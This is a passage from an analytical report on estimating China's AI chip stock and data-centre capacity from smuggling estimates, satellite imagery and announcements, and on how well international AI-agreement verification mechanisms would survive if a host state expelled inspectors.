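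The institute also works from the other end of the trade by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000. Combining them gives these results, alongside two earlier estimates:

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
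|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated a median of 140,000 chips for 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of that count to H100 equivalents, which adjusts for the older, weaker models included. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 as equal to H100s.

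The three estimates overlap partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method and numbers for the dealers. A single discovery can also change an estimate substantially. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, although the actual number of smuggled chips had not changed.

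### Data centres seen from above

Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on finding smugglers. Large AI data centres have cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Together these features help distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and images, then look for building permits. They count the cooling units and fans and calculate:

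IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the servers and their networks. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove that heat, plus the heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used a model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit gives almost the same figure.

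The method fails badly if researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon data centres because they have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 MW, the true value would therefore usually be between about 71 and 140 MW. Epoch adjusted the model using some of the sites it used to measure the error, so the model may be less accurate elsewhere. Errors could be larger in China, where substations are often inside buildings, and in any country where researchers cannot find permits online. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also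 notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to read the images. This makes the work harder to repeat.

The project began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI, and a year later it covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute. The 90% range is 30% to 78%, because nobody knows the world total precisely. The latest version lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI puts the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. A slightly earlier version listed it at 946 MW and 1.112 million H100e.

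Most of the listed sites are American. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' computing clusters and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds, because coverage was limited and China's infrastructure is opaque.

### Two campuses in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot, shows how much analysts can learn about a Chinese site. Builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats two of the zones as AI data centres because they have enough cooling for AI work, and leaves out the third because it does not. Researchers inferred from coloured smears on the fans that buildings were operating. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Water vapour and parked cars provided further clues.

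By August 2026 the institute put the campus at 170 MW and 81,000 H100 equivalents. The power estimate is based largely on equipment that anyone with the images can count. The compute estimate also depends on Huawei filling the halls with its own chips, which is very likely, and on servers occupying about 76% of the racks, a reported average for the wider area. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the campus at 7% of Colossus 2's compute. That matches the older figure for Colossus 2, but the newer figure would reduce the share to 5.5%.

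Less is certain about VNET's campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e but marks the chips' owner and their user, ByteDance, as speculative. It assumes that each building starts operating three months after its structure is finished, and infers the type of chip from what was available at the time. If the campus held chips like those at Colossus 2, the same 221 MW would support about 260,000 H100e. The most recent sharp image dates from May 2026, so the estimate misses anything finished since.

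### From 100 megawatts to a number of chips

A simple example shows how a power estimate becomes a chip count. Suppose that a data centre can draw 100 MW in total and that each chip needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 71,000 chips

An H100 uses 0.7 kW itself, and the other equipment roughly doubles that. Other chips give different answers:

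| Chip | Power per chip, all included | Chips in 100 MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 kW | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.65 kW | 60,000 | 46,000 |

The B200 row multiplies the chip's own 1.2 kW by Epoch AI's factors of 1.74 for servers and networks and 1.2 for cooling and other losses. The Huawei row takes the power per chip implied by the institute's VNET estimate and adds the same 20% for cooling and other losses. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) found a wider gap, with Nvidia's system doing 2.6 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's. At that ratio, the Huawei site would provide about 38,000 H100e.

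The estimate also depends on whether the 100 MW is the building's capacity or its average power draw. If it is capacity, and chips are installed for only 60% of it, the estimate for the Huawei site falls to about 28,000 H100e. If it is average draw, the estimate rises, because large AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. A site averaging 100 MW could therefore have a capacity of 125 to 167 MW, which would provide 125,000 to 167,000 H100e if filled with B200s.

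An analyst who knows only that a site uses "100 MW" can therefore estimate only that it has between 28,000 and 167,000 H100e, a sixfold range. If the power estimate could also be off by a factor of 1.4, the range widens to between 20,000 and 234,000. Few real cases are this uncertain. Knowing that Huawei owns the chips, or that 100 MW is the capacity rather than the average draw, removes much of the range, so a shipping record or a photograph of a server can improve the estimate more than a sharper picture of the roof.

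### Announcements and released models

Companies and local governments often publish capacity figures, but they have reasons to exaggerate. In 2025 ChinaTalk described Chinese media reports of "fake" and "pseudo" clusters of 10,000 GPUs. Plans are even weaker evidence. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reported in May that projects already operating made up only 7.46% of planned computing investment in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, of a one-gigawatt site at Ulanqab. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has not confirmed the report.

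Figures reported honestly can still mislead if their units differ. Ulanqab has 172,000 petaflops in operation, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Epoch AI estimates that the VNET campus there has 243,000 petaflops, more than the whole city's total. The most likely explanation is that the city counts 16-bit operations while Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, which these chips perform about twice as fast. The campus would then account for about 122,000 of the city's 172,000 petaflops. Epoch AI may also have overestimated the number of chips.

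A released model provides a different kind of evidence, because training it must have taken a certain amount of computing. A standard approximation is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, counting only the active ones if the model uses a fraction of them at each step. Tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. Training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 running at 30% of its peak would take about 117,000 days. The developer could have trained the same model with 1,170 chips in 100 days or 11,700 chips in ten.

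If the published figures are true, such a calculation gives a minimum for the computing a developer did. It leaves out failed experiments and unreleased models. It also cannot show where the chips were or who made them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Outsiders can test such a model's abilities, but they depend largely on the company to tell them who made the chips. A developer that had used smuggled Nvidia chips would have an obvious reason to say it had used Chinese ones.

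### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk added up the chips from every source, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
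| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it counted only chips that Chinese companies own and left out smuggled ones. Much of the difference therefore comes from which chips each estimate counts, and a reader who quotes either percentage should state what it includes.

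ChinaTalk's overall range runs almost exactly from the sum of its four low estimates to the sum of its four high ones. The true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the true 90% range is narrower if the errors are independent. However, the author claims confidence only "within an order of magnitude", which is much looser than the printed range suggests. The count also ignores chips that have burned out.

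A companion article by Nick Corvino for ChinaTalk used demand to estimate how many chips China would need for the models it trains and runs. The two authors compared notes only after finishing, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives their combined result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging because the methods have little in common, but both estimates have large gaps and could have matched by luck. For the demand estimate, Corvino assumed that Chinese businesses use AI models through paid connections at about 40% of the American level, and he did not know the computing needs of surveillance and recommendation systems.

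Compute rented abroad is the largest item in the table and the one outsiders have the least evidence about. Renting is generally legal under American rules, so it produces few court cases. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. Satellite images can show a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, but not that its customers are in Beijing.

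ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and the data centre. That objection looks weak when all the chips are in one place, because the training data then has to make the journey only once. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home.

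### Comparison with nuclear plants

A large AI data centre is much easier to notice than a centrifuge plant. The centrifuge hall that Lewis and Lair modelled at Yongbyon would produce about 18,400 SWU a year. Even at 200 kWh per SWU, several times what modern centrifuges need, it would draw only about 0.4 MW. A 100 MW data centre draws more than 200 times as much. If it covers ten hectares, it releases about 1,000 watts of heat per square metre, as much as strong midday sunlight delivers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers infrared images promising for this reason, and also suggests monitoring electricity use, customs records and large payments.

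The difficulty is telling what a data centre is used for once someone has found it. Stray particles can reveal past uranium enrichment, and there are few civilian reasons to enrich to 60%, but chips emit no isotopes and keep no outward trace of what they calculated. The same hall could train a military model one month and recommend videos the next, and its power and cooling equipment would look much the same from above. Other computing facilities, such as those that mine cryptocurrency, also use a great deal of electricity, so high consumption alone does not show that a building is used for AI.

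Outside evidence is better for estimating a country's total capacity than for working out what any particular group is doing with it. A company may own a building, rent its chips to several customers and keep the contracts secret. Even for American sites with permits and public owners, Epoch AI often cannot tell how much of the capacity each AI developer uses.

Wasil and colleagues point out that governments could also hide computing, for example by putting it underground or disguising its heat and power use. They could also spread it across small sites, which requires no disguise. Fourteen sites with 5,000 H100s each would hold about as many chips as the 100 MW site in the example, but each would draw only 7 MW. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites under 100 MW could together account for a significant amount of compute that it has not found. Training one large model across small sites is less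 efficient because the chips have to exchange data over long distances, but engineers are getting better at it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are fewer places to watch. This approach would work better for future chips than for those already sold. Epoch AI's high estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than five times its low estimate, and a record begun today would start with that uncertainty.

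## What would remain known if inspectors left an AI agreement

No international agreement sends inspectors into AI data centres, so nobody has seen what outsiders would still know after inspectors left. Researchers have proposed ways to verify an agreement, but no two rival governments have tried them. Any answer has to come from analysing those proposals and comparing them with the nuclear cases.

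### Where US-Chinese talks stand

The United States and China have discussed AI risks, but neither has announced any plan for inspections. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later gave 27 November as the date of the second round.

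Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements issued after the meeting do not mention this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

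The incident channel would depend on each government deciding to report its own accidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules making their companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

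### Three proposals and their critics

In an early proposal from 2024, Wasil and colleagues considered how to detect data centres that break agreed limits and unauthorised training runs. They list ten methods. A government can use five of them on its own, including satellites and customs data. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which need the host's permission. The other two rely on chips that report their location or any forbidden use. Inspectors in a data centre would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorised training run.

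Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately. Later, chips might report their own location by replying to servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within about 1,000 km. A host could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but to make it seem nearer, the host would have to extract the secret key that signs the replies and use it in a device closer to the server.

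A data centre would keep a register of the work its chips do, and verifiers would check it by re-running some of that work on computers that both sides trust. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified work accounts for 7 million, the other 200,000 would allow about 4 × 10²³ operations, assuming the chips run at 30% of their peak. That is far below a limit of, say, 10²⁶ operations on any one training run.

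*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The researchers argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide a backup if one failed. They acknowledge that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work.

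*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It cites an earlier finding that the most demanding audits, which include surprise visits and destructive tests on sample chips, are not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but does not cover the search for undeclared chips.

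*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification on exported chips before any wider agreement exists. It considers video inspection intrusive mainly while the equipment is being installed, but notes that such methods detect violations and cannot enforce the rules on their own. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses technical feasibility and sets aside objections based on law, commerce or sovereignty. A host that withdraws its consent is raising such an objection, so a technically feasible mechanism can still stop working if the host changes its mind.

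### Which mechanisms depend on consent

The table sorts the proposed mechanisms by what would probably happen if the host withdrew its consent.

| Mechanism | After the host withdraws consent |
|---|---|
| Site visits and staff interviews | Stop |
| Cameras and video inspection | Stop, or the host keeps the recordings |
| Workload registers and re-running of declared work | Stop; earlier results remain |
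| Network monitors and power sensors | Stop sending data |
| Location and activity reports from chips | May fail, or outsiders may cease to trust them |
| Limits built into chips or their connections | May keep working, but nobody can check |
| Satellite and infrared images | Continue; the host may hide more |
| Electricity data | Meters on site stop; spying on the grid can continue |
| Customs and financial records | Continue in other countries |
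| Whistleblowers | Continue, at greater personal risk |
| National intelligence | Continues |

If inspectors left, five of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues list would still work, at least in part. Of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose, only whistleblowers and national intelligence would clearly remain. The three technical layers and the interviews all depend on the host country's permission, so it could end all four with a single decision. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, which is reasonable if the danger is a technical fault or a trick that defeats one device, but not if the host withdraws its permission. Satellite images would also remain, though Baker and colleagues class them as a less robust supplement.

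The remaining methods would also get weaker. Wasil and colleagues worry that a government could stop employees from contacting a verifier, so they suggest regular in-person meetings where staff could talk. Those meetings would end with the inspections. They also suggest that an agreement could improve satellite monitoring by banning interference with it, as New START did, but a host that left the agreement would no longer be bound by that ban.

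Reports from chips are harder to classify. A chip that stops replying may have broken down, lost its internet connection or been moved to a secret site. If it keeps replying, outsiders have to consider whether the host has taken chips apart and extracted their keys while inspectors were away. One proposed safeguard is an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering, but inspectors would need to return to check whether the enclosures were intact.

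### How fast each kind of knowledge would age

Outsiders would lose track of what the chips were doing almost at once, because an operator can start a different job within minutes. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 30% of their peak, can perform about 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day:

10²⁶ ÷ (5.1 × 10²⁴) = about 20 days

Every chip-hour after the inspectors left would be unaccounted for, so the maximum possible amount of secret training at this one site would grow by about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations a month. The host could therefore pass the limit of 10²⁶ operations in less than a month. For comparison, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month.

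The location of the chips would become doubtful within days or weeks. At eight chips per server, 5,000 chips would fill 625 servers. Each server weighs about 130 kg, so the load would be roughly 80 tonnes, which a small convoy of lorries could carry. The new site would need about 7 MW of power and cooling, and connecting the servers would take longer than transporting them. Satellite images of the original building, even if taken throughout the move, might not show that some of its racks were empty.

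A national total would stay useful for longer, since a country cannot double its stock of chips overnight. Suppose the last inspection counted the equivalent of 2 million H100s, and outsiders believe that the country adds between 40,000 and 80,000 a month. Ignoring breakdowns, the total would be between 2.48 and 2.96 million after one year and between 3.44 and 4.88 million after three. The estimate would still be useful, but only while outsiders could estimate the minimum and maximum new supply. This would be easier for a country that imports its chips than for one that makes them, since estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 differ more than fivefold.

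Trained models are the hardest to keep track of. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit it in a little over two hours. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory check would not reveal it as it could reveal a missing drum of uranium. Scher and Thiergart propose strong security to keep model files inside a data centre, together with close monitoring of the building. If the monitoring lapsed even briefly, returning inspectors could check that the original file was still there but could not show that no copy existed elsewhere.

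### When better algorithms make old chips more powerful

The amount of U-235 in uranium does not increase in storage, but an unchanged stock of chips can become more useful because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing. Scher and Thiergart list this progress among the core difficulties of verification.

As an illustration, suppose that training a certain forbidden model takes 100,000 H100s for 20 days when inspectors leave, and that algorithmic efficiency then triples each year. After n years the same model would need:

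100,000 ÷ 3ⁿ chips for 20 days

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, so the table also includes rates half and twice as high:

| Years since inspectors left | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| 1 | 67,000 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 44,000 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 3,700 | 460 |

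At the middle rate, the power needed would fall from about 140 MW to 5 MW in three years. The project would shrink from one of the larger data centres on public record to a building that few analysts would notice. A limit on the number of operations would also become less strict, because after three years a training run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ at the start.

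Tripling is an assumption, and even the range in the table may be too narrow. Researchers cannot measure efficiency directly, so they infer it by comparing models that differ in size, training data and the tests used to judge them. Companies also keep many of their methods secret. An improvement may help with mathematics but not with translation, or work only on very large models. Progress may also slow, or speed up if AI systems do more of the research. A country cut off from foreign researchers might improve more slowly than the rest of the world, although it could still read what others publish.

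The consequences also depend on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If governments fear a specific ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, the danger grows whenever that ability comes to require less computing. Such progress matters less if they mainly fear that a rival will take the lead, because their own developers benefit from it too.

### Would a warning come in time?

Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods can cover for one another. A secret data centre for 100,000 H100s would need new power lines, a great deal of cooling equipment, a large workforce and chips from one of the few companies able to make them. If each of the five methods that survive a withdrawal had an independent 30% chance of revealing the project, the chance that at least one would do so is:

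1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The 30% figure is invented, but the reasoning is sound for a large new site, which would leave several kinds of trace. It is much weaker for a data centre that inspectors already knew about. The host would not need to build anything, import chips or make unusual payments, and the site might draw much the same power as before. If only whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might notice, each with a 30% chance, the combined chance would be 51%, or less if the same secrecy measures worked against both.

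The case that a warning would come too late starts from a standard that Wasil and colleagues set themselves. They count a warning as early only if it arrives before the country has gained a meaningful advantage. Other governments also need time to act:

time to spare = time to complete the violation − time to detect it − time to respond

If outsiders take 60 days to discover a forbidden 20-day training run on existing chips, they learn of it 40 days after it ends. If they discover a secret data centre nine months into an 18-month build, they have the remaining nine months, plus the length of the training run, to respond. Even that might not be enough if governments move slowly. The IAEA Board took almost 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in non-compliance. In that time, a host could finish its model and copy it to places that nobody could find.

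Governments could treat the withdrawal of inspectors as a warning. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, or that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. Either approach would alert governments on the first day. But a state may refuse for other reasons. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors when he had no banned weapons left to hide, and Iran says it fears another attack. Calling refusal a breach would settle the legal question without showing what the chips were doing, and governments that disagreed about the host's motives would probably disagree about how to respond.

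The two cases differ mainly in how large and slow they assume a dangerous violation must be. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Such a project gives sources time to notice it and involves many people who might talk. The argument that warning would come too late assumes that a country could gain a decisive advantage within weeks, using chips it already has.

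Developers run many experiments before a final training run, which suggests that a violation would take a long time. A 20-day run might come at the end of a year's work by hundreds of people. However, a host could do much of that work openly while the agreement was in force, as long as each experiment stayed below the limit, and withdraw only for the last step. It could also start from a permitted model and train it further. As algorithms improved, a small, fast violation would become easier with each year that inspectors were away.

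An agreement could try to slow the last step. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a finished model's answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 780 groups, and a host that expelled the inspectors would have to rewire the groups before using the whole site for training.

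Scher and Thiergart also want engineers to start developing chips that can only run finished models, a restriction that would not depend on cameras or inspectors. Nobody has shown how long such measures would delay a government with skilled engineers. A delay of a few days would add little warning time, but several months would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies a better chance to notice the work while other governments could still respond.
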